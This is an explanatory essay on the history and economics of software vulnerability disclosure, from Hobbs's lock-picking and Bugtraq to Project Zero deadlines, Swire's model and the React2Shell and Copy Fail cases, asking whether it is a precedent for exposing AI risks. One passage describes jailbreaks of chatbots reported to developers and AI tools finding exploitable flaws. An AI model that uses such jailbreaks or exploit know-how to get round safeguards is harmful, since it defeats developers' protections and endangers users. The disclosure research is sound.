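# Software vulnerability disclosure as a precedent for exposing AI risks early

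## What is vulnerability disclosure, and what is it thought to show about AI?

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling other people about security flaws in computer systems. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker can use to break a system's security, for instance by reading private files or taking control of a server. Anyone who finds one has to choose whom to tell, how soon, and how much to say. Security researchers argued over those choices for decades before most settled on a shared routine. People still disagree strongly about the right way to disclose vulnerabilities, according to *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, a page by CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon University centre that has coordinated such reports the longest.

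People outside computer security are interested in vulnerability disclosure because it looks like a precedent for artificial intelligence. A common argument is that software became safer because researchers kept exposing its flaws, so early and visible AI failures should make society safer too. How far that argument holds depends a good deal on what happens to a flaw after someone finds it.

### One bug, from discovery to installation

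React is a free code library that programmers use to build websites. In November 2025 the security researcher Lachlan Davidson reported a flaw in the part of it that runs on web servers. When a visitor's browser sends a request to such a server, React unpacks the data in the request and turns it into a function call. An attacker without an account on the server could write a request that made React run the attacker's code there while unpacking the data. React (2025) rated the flaw 10.0 out of 10 for severity.

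An *exploit* is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. A vulnerability can exist in a product for years before anyone writes an exploit for it.

On 29 November, Davidson privately reported the flaw to Meta, which created React, through Meta's bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for such reports. The React team was the *vendor*, meaning whoever maintains the affected product and can issue a repair. Volunteers who maintain a small open-source project are also its vendor, even if they sell nothing. CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* (coordinated vulnerability disclosure) adds the *deployer*, whoever has to install the repair, such as a website owner, and the *coordinator*, an outside body that helps the others work together.

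Meta's security staff confirmed the flaw on 30 November. By 1 December the React team had a *patch*, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Before publishing it, the team worked with hosting companies and other open-source projects to check the patch and put temporary protections in place. On 3 December it released the patch and announced the flaw together. The announcement labelled the flaw CVE-2025-55182, its number in a public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities.

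This sequence is called *coordinated disclosure*. The finder tells the vendor privately and publishes later, usually after a patch or a deadline. Under *full disclosure*, Davidson would have published the details immediately, even without a patch. The time between the private report and publication is the *disclosure window*, and React's lasted only four days. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for vulnerabilities in Google's and other companies' products, gives vendors 90 days. It publishes at the deadline if no fix has reached users, but waits another 30 days if a fix arrives in time. The team still uses this deadline. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025), a running list of pending reports, includes some sent to Apple on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

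One reason to give a vendor a deadline, even if it is already working on the problem, is that it might otherwise take its time. Another is *rediscovery*, when someone else independently finds the same vulnerability. Secrecy protects users only while nobody hostile has found it. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) with the National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts. The document warns that, because of rediscovery, long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk. It adds that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak.

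AI tools have made rediscovery much more common, at least in some places. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for Linux, the operating system core that runs much of the internet. Tarreau said the team was seeing something new every day, with two people reporting the same bug after finding it with different tools. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now tells anyone who found a bug with AI help to treat it as already public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. Disclosure windows have also begun to shrink. The AI company Anthropic will cut its own from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. The new windows apply to flaws that the company finds in other people's software from 1 January 2027.

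When the React team announced the vulnerability, it named the affected versions and urged everyone to upgrade, but held back the technical details until the patch had spread. This gave users very little extra time. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, reports in its *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* that it saw scanning and attempted attacks within hours of the announcement. Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, recounts that a genuine exploit was circulating publicly after about 30 hours and that he released his own several hours later. An open-source patch is a strong clue to the flaw it fixes, since anyone can compare the old code with the new to see what changed.

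Meanwhile, website owners had to install the patch, and many had not. The time between a patch's release and its installation by users is called the *patch gap*. Days after the release, the monitoring group Shadowserver still found vulnerable code at more than 165,000 internet addresses and 644,000 domains, CyberScoop reported, and the security company Palo Alto Networks counted over 50 organisations that the attacks had hit. Some of the delay came before users could act, because other software, such as the website framework Next.js, contained React's faulty code and needed its own updates. Willis (2025), writing for Google's team, uses the term "upstream patch gap" for the period when one vendor has a fix but the companies that build on its product have not yet passed it on. Willis points out that the flaw is fixed for end users only once the update is on their device.

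### The claim that exposure makes defences stronger

*Exposure hardening* is the claim that making a danger visible early leads people to build stronger defences against it. It is a claim about cause and effect, and it has five links:

1. A danger becomes visible.
2. Someone who is able to act on it notices.
3. A remedy exists, or that person can make one.
4. The remedy spreads to the people at risk.
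5. Attackers gain less from the exposure than defenders do.

In React's case, the first three links took about two days from the private report. The fourth was still incomplete a week later, with hundreds of thousands of sites exposed. The fifth is hard to judge. Attackers plainly gained something from the announcement, but that has to be compared with what would have happened if Davidson had kept quiet and the flaw had stayed in place. Someone less scrupulous might have found it next, leaving site owners with neither a warning nor a patch, and the timeline of one bug is not enough to estimate how likely that was.

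Some writers apply the same reasoning beyond software. OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* argues that societies learned to live with fire by building layers of protection, from hydrants to building codes, and that electricity followed the same path. This is evidence that people can build defences once they understand a danger, but weaker evidence that seeing a danger early is enough, because the Foundation also says that fire burned cities to the ground before those protections existed.

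Sceptics mostly dispute the second link. *Will there be warning shots?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the danger of superintelligent AI, imagines a terrorist using AI to make a devastating bioweapon. AI companies might respond that the real problem was AI in the wrong hands, and ask for freedom to build a better pandemic-defence AI even faster. Everybody would notice the disaster, but many would draw a conclusion that did nothing about the danger of superintelligence. *The Lemoine Effect*, on the same site, describes a different failure, in which the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early, others rightly dismiss it, and people keep dismissing it after the technology has improved. The name comes from Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for saying that one of the company's chatbots was sentient.

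Neither scenario looks much like Davidson's report to Meta, because a good bug report goes to a particular team and comes with a way to check it. The Linux kernel documentation requires a reproducer, meaning a set of steps or a small program that triggers the problem, and says that a problem nobody can reproduce does not count as a security bug. That rule leaves little room for dispute over whether the flaw is real, though people may still argue about how serious it is. A public alarm about AI often has no such test and no obvious recipient. So the second link may be strong in software for reasons that have little to do with visibility itself.

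### Three things that "exposing an AI risk" can mean

People use the same phrase for quite different acts, and the five links look different for each.

Reporting a flaw in an AI system is the closest act to ordinary disclosure. An *AI flaw* is behaviour of an AI system that breaks its security, safety or stated policy, whether or not it is a software bug. Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that makes a chatbot give instructions its developer has forbidden (a "jailbreak") and reports it to the developer. The researcher is the finder, and the developer is the vendor, who can try to change the system. But the comparison is a little loose. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that they differed on which problems counted and what information a reporter should supply. Only three allowed anonymous reports. A single jailbreak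 can also work on many companies' models at once, and since recipients do not pass reports on by default, the finder has to contact each company separately. It is still an open question whether a developer can remove the behaviour as completely as React's programmers removed their bug.

Publishing a weakness that an AI found in some other product is a different act, because the AI is the finder's tool. The security company Theori did this in April 2026 with a Linux vulnerability that it named Copy Fail. Im (2026) explains in *Copy Fail* that Linux keeps copies of recently used files in memory, and that the flaw let an ordinary user overwrite four bytes at a time in the copy of any file that user could read. By altering a program that runs with full administrator rights, the user could take over the machine. The exploit was a 732-byte script, and the flaw had been open to attack since 2017.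 Taeyang Lee, a researcher at Theori, suspected that this area of the code was weak and gave the company's AI tool a hint of a few sentences. The scan took about an hour. Apart from using an AI tool, Theori followed the familiar process of coordinated disclosure: it reported the flaw privately on 23 March, Linux developers added the patch to the main version of the kernel on 1 April, and the article came out on 29 April.

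The phrase can also mean showing or releasing an AI capability that others could misuse. A developer might publish test results that reveal how well a model breaks into computers, or let outsiders use the model. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI argues for "controlled acceleration", which means quickly giving trusted defenders advanced capabilities while keeping monitoring and safeguards against misuse. The idea of using a model's release to prepare society goes back at least to OpenAI's staged release of the text generator GPT-2 in 2019. It raises a question about the third link, because the capability is not a defect that its developer can patch, so everyone it threatens has to supply the remedy. In an open letter published in 2026, OpenAI asks organisations to strengthen their defences now, and to use other controls where patching a system would disrupt an essential service.

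Release can also be permanent. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an *open-weight model* (the numbers that determine its behaviour), so the developer cannot recall or update copies that people already have. If disclosing a bug turns out to have been a mistake, the vendor can still patch it, but a developer who regrets releasing an open-weight model has no comparable remedy.

One publication can reveal both a software flaw and a way to find more flaws with AI. The Copy Fail article told Linux users about a hole in their systems, and it also showed everyone, including attackers, that an AI tool with a short hint could find such a hole in an hour. Linux developers could patch the hole, but no change to the kernel would stop the method from working on other software. The security precedent may therefore apply to revealing the flaw but not to revealing the method.

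### What a precedent can contribute

A precedent here is past experience that people use to reason about a new case. Computer security offers several lessons, and some could hold for AI even if others do not.

Vulnerability disclosure is expected to work because a deadline pressures the vendor to produce a patch, and publication gives users a reason to install it. This reasoning applies to AI only where disclosure can pressure someone who is able to fix the problem. It may apply to an AI developer who receives a jailbreak report, but it applies much less well to the operator of an old hospital system that cannot go offline and is threatened by a new and capable hacking model.

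Security researchers also measure how long vendors take to produce a patch, how many users install it, and how soon attacks begin. These measurements are better evidence than a single striking case like React. A well-funded company confirmed that report within a day, which is little evidence of what happens when a report goes to one unpaid volunteer. Even a careful average over thousands of software bugs could be badly misleading about dangers that can't be patched, because a patch was usually possible for those bugs.

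Security also has institutions that support disclosure. These include a common catalogue of flaws, coordinators who can bring many companies together, and "safe harbour" promises, in which a company agrees not to take legal action against researchers who look for flaws in good faith. CISA supplies sample wording for such a promise. Some of this is already being adapted for AI. Longpre and colleagues built their reporting system with help from CERT/CC, and it lets a person send one report to several developers and coordinators. In July 2026 the White House launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches, according to the law firm Steptoe. Institutions may be the easiest part to copy, because a reporting channel can work even for problems that nobody yet knows how to fix.

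## Why did security researchers argue over publishing flaws, and what did they settle on?

Locksmiths had much the same argument long before computers. In 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs came to London for the Great Exhibition and picked two locks that the British had thought unpickable. Chubb's "detector" lock took him half an hour at most. Bramah & Co. had kept the other in its shop window for decades, with an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could open it. Hobbs opened it in 51 hours of work over 16 days. *The spectacle of security* (Churchill, 2015) describes how Hobbs kept pressure on the bolt while moving the levers inside the lock one at a time, until each lined up and let the bolt pass.

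*The Times* worried that a taste for lock-picking would spread to the wrong people, and some journalists refused to print the method. Locksmiths made a similar complaint in 2003, when the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to make master keys. Hobbs and Dodd gave the classic reply in their 1853 *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*. "Rogues are very keen in their profession", they wrote, and already knew more than any book could teach them. They compared this to the watering of milk, which dairymen already knew all about, so exposing it only taught buyers to be careful.

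Both sides turned out to be partly wrong. Burglars do not seem to have taken up Hobbs's method. The safe-maker George Price looked into 36 safe-breakings of the 1860s and found only two in which the thieves had picked the lock. Lock-makers did respond, adding false notches and moving guards over the keyhole, and patent applications rose, helped by a change in patent law. But thieves were copying keys, drilling, and in one famous burglary of 1865 hammering wedges into the frame of a safe until the door gave way. Churchill argues that the contests had kept the industry focused on locks while it neglected safes. Exposure did lead people to build better defences in this case, but mainly against the lock-picking Hobbs had demonstrated rather than the methods burglars were using.

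### Private reports that vendors could ignore

In computing, the early practice was to keep flaws secret. CERT/CC opened in 1988 as a clearing house for vulnerabilities. People reported flaws to it, and it checked them, told the vendor, and published the details once a fix was available. According to the security writer Bruce Schneier (2001), in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, the weakness was that a vendor could avoid publication by never producing a fix. Many flaws went unfixed for years, and some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to talk about them.

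Scott Chasin started the Bugtraq mailing list in November 1993 as an alternative. Anyone could post, and at first nobody moderated the posts or removed details. In *From subversives to CEOs*, Goerzen and Coleman (2022) describe people with NASA and university addresses swapping details with underground hackers.

In a December 1994 Bugtraq thread, *Security through obscurity*, members compared CERT/CC with 8lgm, a group that announced flaws even when there was no fix. Littlefield (1994) complained that he heard nothing from CERT/CC until either an intruder had used the bug on his own site or the vendor had a fix ready, months or years later. After an 8lgm announcement, he had to scramble to switch off or work around the faulty program, but at least he knew which systems were in danger. Miller (1994) preferred 8lgm because vendors reacted to its "credible threat" of disclosure, whereas reports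 to CERT/CC did nothing to motivate them.

### The case for publishing everything

In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), Schneier turned these complaints into an economic argument. He says that vulnerabilities are largely an externality, meaning a harm that falls on someone other than the company that caused it. Users lose their data, while the vendor loses mostly reputation, so a vendor will spend money on repairs only if the flaw becomes a public-relations problem. Vendors ignored the details researchers sent them privately, and when researchers announced a flaw but withheld the details, vendors called it "theoretical". They fixed flaws only after researchers published the complete details.

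Microsoft's record fits this account fairly well. In March 1997 the programmer Jeremy Allison released a tool that let anyone with administrator access copy the scrambled passwords from a Windows NT machine. Microsoft replied that this was not a security flaw. Goerzen and Coleman recount that hackers criticized and increasingly ridiculed the company for years, and that by 2002 Bill Gates had declared security its highest priority and it was hiring some of its old critics. But several very damaging attacks had also hit Microsoft's products by then, so it is hard to say how much of the change the critics caused.

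Supporters of full disclosure wanted to put pressure on vendors, but they also thought that attackers often knew about a flaw already. A USENIX (1999) article bases its argument on the likelihood that others will find the same flaw. Publication therefore tells defenders something that at least some attackers know. It also lets customers judge what they are buying. Schneier's example was Niels Ferguson, a researcher who found a flaw in Intel's system for encrypting digital video but withheld the details because he feared prosecution under US copyright law. Intel dismissed the break as theoretical. Without the details, prospective buyers could not check the claim and had to decide whom to trust.

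Schneier also described the dispute using a graph of a single flaw's danger over time. The danger rises as more people learn of the flaw, and jumps when someone writes an exploit that unskilled people can run. It falls when the vendor issues a patch, though never to zero, because of the patch gap. The area under the curve is the "window of exposure", and everyone wants it to be small. People who favour secrecy try to keep the curve low by limiting who knows about the flaw, while those who favour publication accept a higher peak in the hope that the patch will come sooner.

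Schneier, the best-known defender of full disclosure, mostly defended it for flaws that a vendor could repair. He opposed publishing flaws in critical systems that nobody could easily fix, such as air traffic control, and thought it irresponsible to hand out easy-to-use attack tools.

### The case against

In October 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice of publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting flaws "information anarchy". In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) pointed to five worms (programs that spread themselves from computer to computer) that had done billions of dollars of damage in the past year. Each used a flaw for which someone had published such instructions, and some reused the published code and file names.

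Elias Levy, who ran Bugtraq at the time, disputed the most famous example, the Code Red worm. Many people blamed the worm on a detailed advisory that the security company eEye had published about the flaw it used. Levy (2001) pointed out that the worm attacked the flaw by a different and more sophisticated method than eEye had described, and that Microsoft's own advisory was just as likely to have prompted it. His points do not rebut Culp's argument about the worms that copied published code.

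Culp also denied that details help users. He argued that an administrator needs to know which patch to install but does not have to understand the attack, just as a person can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. Publication had not frightened users into acting, either. Patches for all five flaws had been available before the worms appeared, some for as long as a year, but few people had installed them.

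This last point is probably Culp's best, because pressure on vendors cannot make users install patches sooner. But it also weakens his own proposal, which was for researchers to wait for the patch and then describe the flaw's effects without explaining how to exploit it. The patch itself gives clues to the flaw, as with React, so users who wait a year to install it may be at risk even if the researcher leaves out those details.

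Marcus Ranum, who had built early firewalls and opposed disclosure since the mid-1990s, attacked the practice in *The Vulnerability Disclosure Game* (Ranum, 2007). He wrote that after a decade of disclosure, people were finding vulnerabilities at much the same rate as ever, security had become more expensive but no better, and researchers were announcing holes mainly to advertise themselves. In 2001, Schneier had looked back over nearly the same period and concluded that disclosure helped much more than it hurt, since companies now repaired flaws quickly and fewer attacks came without warning. Neither offered measurements. A steady rate of discovery could mean that disclosure had failed, or that there was far more software and many more people looking.

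The two sides also had different attackers in mind. Weld Pond, a hacker who answered an earlier speech of Ranum's, conceded that ending full disclosure would mean fewer teenagers defacing websites with borrowed tools. But he argued that people able to find or buy their own flaws could then use them for months without anyone noticing. If he was right, secrecy leaves fewer but more dangerous attackers, and whether that is worse than disclosure depends on what the attackers are after.

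Richard Clarke, President George W. Bush's adviser on computer security, argued for narrower disclosure at the Black Hat hacker conference in 2002. He said that anyone who finds a flaw should tell the vendor, go to the government if the vendor does nothing, and tell everyone else only once there is a patch, according to InternetNews' *Government Against Full Disclosure of Vulnerabilities*. He also drew cheers in the same speech for saying that the industry had to produce better software, eWeek's *Clarke Lambastes Software Industry* reported. But if a patch never came, his rule left users as uninformed as they had been under CERT/CC's old practice.

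### A deadline as a bargain

As a compromise, researchers reported flaws privately to the vendor and set a date for publishing them. According to Schneier, this was based on the discovery that threatening to publish a flaw is almost as good as publishing it.

A vendor who receives a private report of a flaw has reasons to put off the repair, which costs money and delays other work. Waiting does the vendor little harm if the finder will stay quiet indefinitely. But if the finder will publish in 45 days, a vendor who waits risks customers learning that the flaw is still open and that the company knew about it. A vendor who fixes the flaw in time can announce it alongside the patch and look competent. Users also benefit, because attackers don't get the details before a patch is available.

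For this to work, the vendor has to believe the threat to publish. But publishing before there is a patch may hurt the people the finder wants to protect, so a conscientious finder will be tempted to wait a little longer when the date arrives, and vendors know that. A standing public rule helps because the finder has made the decision in advance and for every vendor. Schneier adds that the arrangement remains a good idea only as long as full disclosure is the threat behind it.

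CERT/CC adopted a deadline for publishing flaws in October 2000. Shawn Hernan, its team leader for vulnerability handling, announced the change on Bugtraq, a mailing list that had grown up in protest at CERT/CC's old policy (*New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, 2000). From 9 October, CERT/CC would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. It would publish sooner if attackers were already using the flaw, and later if the repair meant changing an established standard. It still would not publish code for exploiting flaws (ZDNet UK, *CERT to disclose software flaws*, 2000), so supporters of full disclosure got a deadline but not everything they wanted published.

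CERT/CC still uses the 45-day deadline. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* calls this pretty tough for a large organisation to meet and says that a shorter deadline would not realistically help. It also argues against simply staying silent, because without some orderly way to disclose, people who find flaws often feel that they have no choice but to publish them to force the vendor to act.

David Litchfield, who had found dozens of flaws, grew tired of waiting for vendors and decided to give them one week, eWeek reported. He would then announce the flaw and a workaround, but not the technical details. In 2003 the Organization for Internet Safety, a group of software and security companies, proposed a slower schedule. The vendor would typically get 30 days to produce a fix, and users another 30 to install it, before the finder released details that could help attackers, according to OODA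 Loop. An early draft also recommended binding arbitration when finder and vendor could not agree, Datamation's *Draft Vuln Warning Guidelines Released* reported. The plan was voluntary, and some researchers disliked it (Fisher, 2003, *Security Experts Tighten Grip on Flaws Process*).

The best-known deadline is the 90 days that Project Zero has given vendors since it began in 2014. In 2015 it allowed a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors whose patch was nearly ready. In 2020 it tried waiting the full 90 days even when the patch came early, to give users time to install it. Under its present rule, adopted in 2021 and known as "90 + 30", if a vendor issues a patch within 90 days, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the patch. A patch on day 20 therefore leads to publication on day 50, and a patch on day 85 to publication on day 115. For flaws that attackers are already using,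 the vendor gets seven days instead of 90.

In July 2025 the team added its running list of pending reports to try to shorten the upstream patch gap. Each entry appears within about a week of the private report and contains no details of the flaw itself.

### People who did not join in

The settlement never covered everyone. In July 2005 Michael Lynn, a researcher at the company Internet Security Systems, was due to show the Black Hat conference how an attacker could run code on Cisco's routers, the machines that direct much of the internet's traffic. Cisco had patched the flaw that April, but it and Lynn's employer still wanted to stop the talk, and Cisco had people tear the pages out of the printed conference book. Lynn resigned and spoke anyway. The companies went to court, and within a day Lynn had agreed to an injunction against repeating the material. b2fxxx's *Schneier on Ciscogate*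 (2005) quotes a column in which Schneier complained that companies treat vulnerabilities as public-relations problems before technical ones.

Courts disagreed about whether to let researchers publish flaws. In August 2008 a federal judge in Boston temporarily barred three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from presenting weaknesses in the city's transit fare system. That summer a Dutch court let researchers publish flaws in a widely used smart-card chip, over the objections of its maker, NXP. The court reasoned that the harm to NXP came from making and selling a flawed chip, not from the article. Schneier (2008), in *Boston Court's Meddling With "Full Disclosure" Is Unwelcome*, thought the Dutch court was exactly right.

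Money also led some finders to sell flaws rather than publish them. Ranum had blamed disclosure for creating a grey market in exploits, where researchers sold to whichever security company or spyware maker bid higher. Schneier, in *The Vulnerabilities Market and the Future of Security*, saw the market as a threat to disclosure. When finders worked mainly for fame, they had a reason to publish, and published flaws usually got patched. A buyer who wants to use a flaw pays the finder to keep it secret. In 2015 the broker Zerodium announced that a team had won its $1 million bounty for a way to break into iPhones remotely. Ranum and Schneier may both be right, since the public hunt for flaws trained the people who later sold them.

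Governments were among the buyers, and they also found flaws themselves. US officials decide what to do with these flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the vendor submits it to a board from intelligence, military, law-enforcement and civilian departments. The board decides whether the government tells the vendor or keeps the flaw secret for spying, police work or military operations. The stated default is to tell the vendor, but a contract with a private seller or an agreement with a foreign partner can prevent this.

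The board has to weigh how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and whether enough people would install a patch to make up for what attackers could learn from it. Schneier and Culp argued about much the same questions. Officials also consider the intelligence they would lose, and outsiders can't see how they weigh it.

A flaw in Windows shows how such secrecy can fail. The US National Security Agency used the flaw for years while keeping it secret, so Microsoft could not repair it. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's exploit the next month. In May, the WannaCry ransomware used the exploit to spread to more than 200,000 computers, many of whose owners had not installed the patch.

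### What the compromise needed

Coordinated disclosure works best when the product has a vendor that can be found, can fix the flaw, and cares about its reputation. A large software company usually meets these conditions. An abandoned product has nobody to receive a private report. An unpaid volunteer may have no sales to lose and no spare time, so a deadline adds stress without making them much more able to fix the flaw. When the flaw is in a shared standard, many vendors have to patch it, and one that publishes its patch early may expose the customers of all the others.

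Coordinators exist in large part because some flaws affect many vendors. Under CERT/CC's policy, its staff pass the report to the affected vendors and negotiate a different publication date if necessary. They may also tell outside experts, operators of critical infrastructure, and vendors whose products are not vulnerable, if CERT/CC trusts them and thinks they can help. When a vendor disputes the assessment, CERT/CC publishes the vendor's statement as well. A lone researcher could do some of this but would struggle to reach fifty companies or persuade them all that the date was fair.

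All these people also need a common name for the flaw. Before the CVE catalogue began in 1999, security tools could list the same vulnerability under different names, so customers could not easily tell whether one company's patch fixed the flaw described in another's warning. Many vendors now assign CVE numbers to flaws in their own products, which gives them some power over what enters the catalogue, so CERT/CC assigns the number if a vendor declines to. Public vulnerability databases also refer to the Bugtraq list. When its new operators relaunched it in August 2026, Bugtraq (2026) counted more than 120,000 references to the list and its website in those databases.

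Finders also need some legal protection. A researcher who expects a lawsuit may stay silent, as Ferguson did, sell the flaw, or post it anonymously. A vendor who can get an injunction has much less reason to fear a deadline. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring computer-hacking charges over good-faith security research. But private companies can still sue, so a researcher's safety depends partly on whether the vendor offers a safe harbour.

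## When should publishing a flaw help defenders more than attackers?

Schneier and Culp each had examples that suited their own side, so more examples were unlikely to settle the matter. Peter Swire, a law professor at Ohio State University and formerly the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, tried to work out when each side would be right. He started from two slogans. People in computer security say there is "no security through obscurity", meaning that a system isn't safe if its safety depends on attackers not knowing how it works. The other slogan, "loose lips sink ships", was a Second World War warning against careless talk. When Swire announced his paper on the Full Disclosure mailing list in August 2004, he wrote that both slogans are often wrong.

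### Two effects of publication

Publishing a flaw can tip off attackers who would otherwise have missed it. It can also help defenders by showing them how to fix the flaw or alerting more of them to it. Cybersecurity Wiki's summary of Swire's article *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* lists four cases, depending on how large each effect is.

| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
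|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source: outsiders check and improve code that anyone can read | Public domain: facts that everyone can already look up |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing: the FBI and CIA exchange what they know | Military: the position of a minefield |

The two slogans belong in opposite corners of the table. An army knows who its soldiers are and can order them to change their defences, so it gains little by telling everyone else. A software company often doesn't know who its customers are and can't give them orders. In an early draft of the same argument, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) imagined Microsoft telling only authorised technicians how to fix a flaw in its e-mail program, Outlook. Thousands of people, perhaps millions, would need the secret to repair every copy, so attackers would probably hear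 of it too.

A newly found software flaw often belongs in the information-sharing box because its details help both attackers and defenders. Who hears first then matters a great deal, which is a reason to begin with a private report to the vendor. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe later weighed how publishing AI research could help attackers against how it could help defenders.

### The pit covered with leaves

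Swire's main example of useful secrecy was a pit in a path, with a sharpened stake at the bottom and leaves over the top. A first-time trespasser may well fall in, but one who gets past the pit will walk around it next time and can tell friends where it is. How well the pit works therefore depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt, and whether they pass on what they learn.

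Most attacks on computers score high on all three. A hacker can probe a company's firewall (the barrier that filters traffic into its network) thousands of times from another continent, without the risk to life that soldiers face when they storm a walled city. By 2001 the US military was reporting more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers. Hackers can also study a popular program on their own machines, and a method that works on one copy will usually work on millions of others. They can publish that method within the hour. Swire concluded that secrecy is a poor defence for firewalls, mass-market software and encryption, which need protection strong enough to work without it.

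Secrecy still helps when attackers learn nothing from an attempt. A burglar who walks past a hidden camera, for example, may never know it was there. Secrecy also helps against a large attack that nobody can rehearse. Someone who wants to bring down a power grid might have to disable several control centres in the right order, and small probes would not reveal how the whole grid would respond.

Nobody in this debate wanted to publish passwords or encryption keys, though these are secrets too. Swire explains that because keys differ, an attacker who steals one person's key still has to start again with the next person's, even if everyone knows how the encryption method works. He suggested that vendors might get some of the same benefit by shipping a program in many slightly different versions, although the variations could introduce new bugs.

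Defenders also learn from attacks. Swire thought that openness could make a system stronger over time, because vendors want to protect their reputations when their flaws become known and because outside experts often know more about security than the system's owner. The case for open source is most vulnerable in its assumptions that publication gives attackers little help, that it leads to better designs, and that those designs reach other users. If any of these assumptions is wrong, secrecy may be the better choice.

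Swire especially doubted the first assumption. Security experts told him that knowledge of a new attack often spreads surprisingly slowly. Many attackers were "script kiddies", who follow someone else's instructions and get stuck if a step doesn't work. Keeping quiet until a patch is ready protects users from these people, even if it does nothing against a skilled attacker who has already found the flaw.

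### Are computers too different for the comparison?

Dave Aitel, an exploit writer at the security company Immunity, replied on the mailing list the next morning that the paper was "academic fluff". He thought analogies between the physical world and computing fail completely. He asked whether Swire knew if anyone had hacked him that day, and whether he knew if anyone had stolen his chair. Swire would notice a missing chair, but he might not notice that someone had copied a file, because the original would still be there.

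Aitel also objected to Swire's example of a booby-trapped program with twelve ways in, eleven of which would make it freeze permanently. Swire thought this would deter a hacker who had only one copy. Aitel explained that one copy is enough, because a researcher who controls the machine can return the program to an earlier state and try again as often as necessary.

Swire answered that he had never claimed computers and buildings were alike in every way. Computer attacks usually involve many attempts, learning from each one, and communication among attackers, but some physical attacks do too. He took the point about unlimited attempts as support for his argument. Aitel disagreed, saying that Swire often used "attack" to mean breaking into someone's live system, while he himself meant taking a program apart in private to look for flaws.

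Aitel was right about the booby traps, but his correction strengthens Swire's conclusion about mass-market software, since hidden traps are even less useful if attackers can practise without limit. Attackers may not be able to practise freely, though, on a program that runs only on someone else's server. Aitel accepted that web applications were one of the few such exceptions, and much more software runs that way today.

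Swire's model is hard to apply because a defender has to estimate what attackers already know, and there is very little evidence about attackers who work in private and leave no trace. Adam Shostack made a similar criticism in *Swire on Disclosure*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He thought that L, Swire's variable for how much an attacker learns from each attempt, was harder to estimate than Swire allowed. A defender who sets L too low will expect a secret to last for weeks when it may last for days. Swire agreed that L is often hard to estimate. His model is useful for deciding which facts matter, but defenders still have to find those facts.

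Another list member, Barry Fitzgerald, thought Swire had exaggerated the gap between the two camps. Supporters of free software want people to be able to inspect programs they have received, but do not ask an army to publish designs for missiles it keeps to itself. On this view, the slogans conflict less than they seem to because they are mostly about different things.

### Why a vendor waits too long

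Even if publishing a flaw would be best for everybody, whoever decides may have other interests. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarises a second article by Swire, from 2006, on this problem. A company considers both whether openness would make its system safer and whether it would help against competitors, so its decision can be far from what is best for society.

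The economists Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu turned the vendor's side of this into a small model in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). A vendor receives a private report and chooses the time t at which to release a patch. It picks the t that makes this sum as small as possible:

C(t) + kL(t)

C(t) is the cost of developing the patch, which is higher if the vendor hurries. L(t) is the loss customers suffer because of the flaw (not Swire's L), which grows as they wait. The vendor bears a share k of that loss, for example through lost sales. In practice k is usually well below 1, so a vendor that waits saves the full cost of hurrying but bears only part of the added loss. It therefore releases the patch later than would be best overall.

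Some invented figures illustrate the effect of a deadline. Suppose a patch costs $3.6 million divided by the number of days the vendor takes, or $60,000 on day 60 and $30,000 on day 120. Until the patch arrives, customers lose an average of $1,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $10,000 a day once it is public. The vendor bears a quarter of those losses.

With no deadline, the vendor does best by waiting until day 120. At that point one more day of delay would save it about $250 in development and cost it $250 in lost business. The total cost to the vendor and its customers is $150,000. A patch on day 60 would lower that total to $120,000, but the vendor has no reason to choose that date.

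Now suppose the finder will publish on day 60. Until then, each day of delay still costs the vendor only $250, so it has no reason to finish early. After publication, each day of delay would cost it $2,500 and save it only about $1,000. Because of the threat of publication, the vendor releases the patch on day 60, and customers never suffer the $10,000-a-day losses.

Publishing on the first day would make the vendor work even faster, and the patch would arrive around day 38. But customers would lose $10,000 a day until then, bringing the total cost to about $474,000, more than three times the cost of permanent secrecy. A 30-day deadline also does badly in this example. Meeting it would be so expensive that the vendor prefers to miss it by about eight days, bringing the total cost to roughly $204,000.

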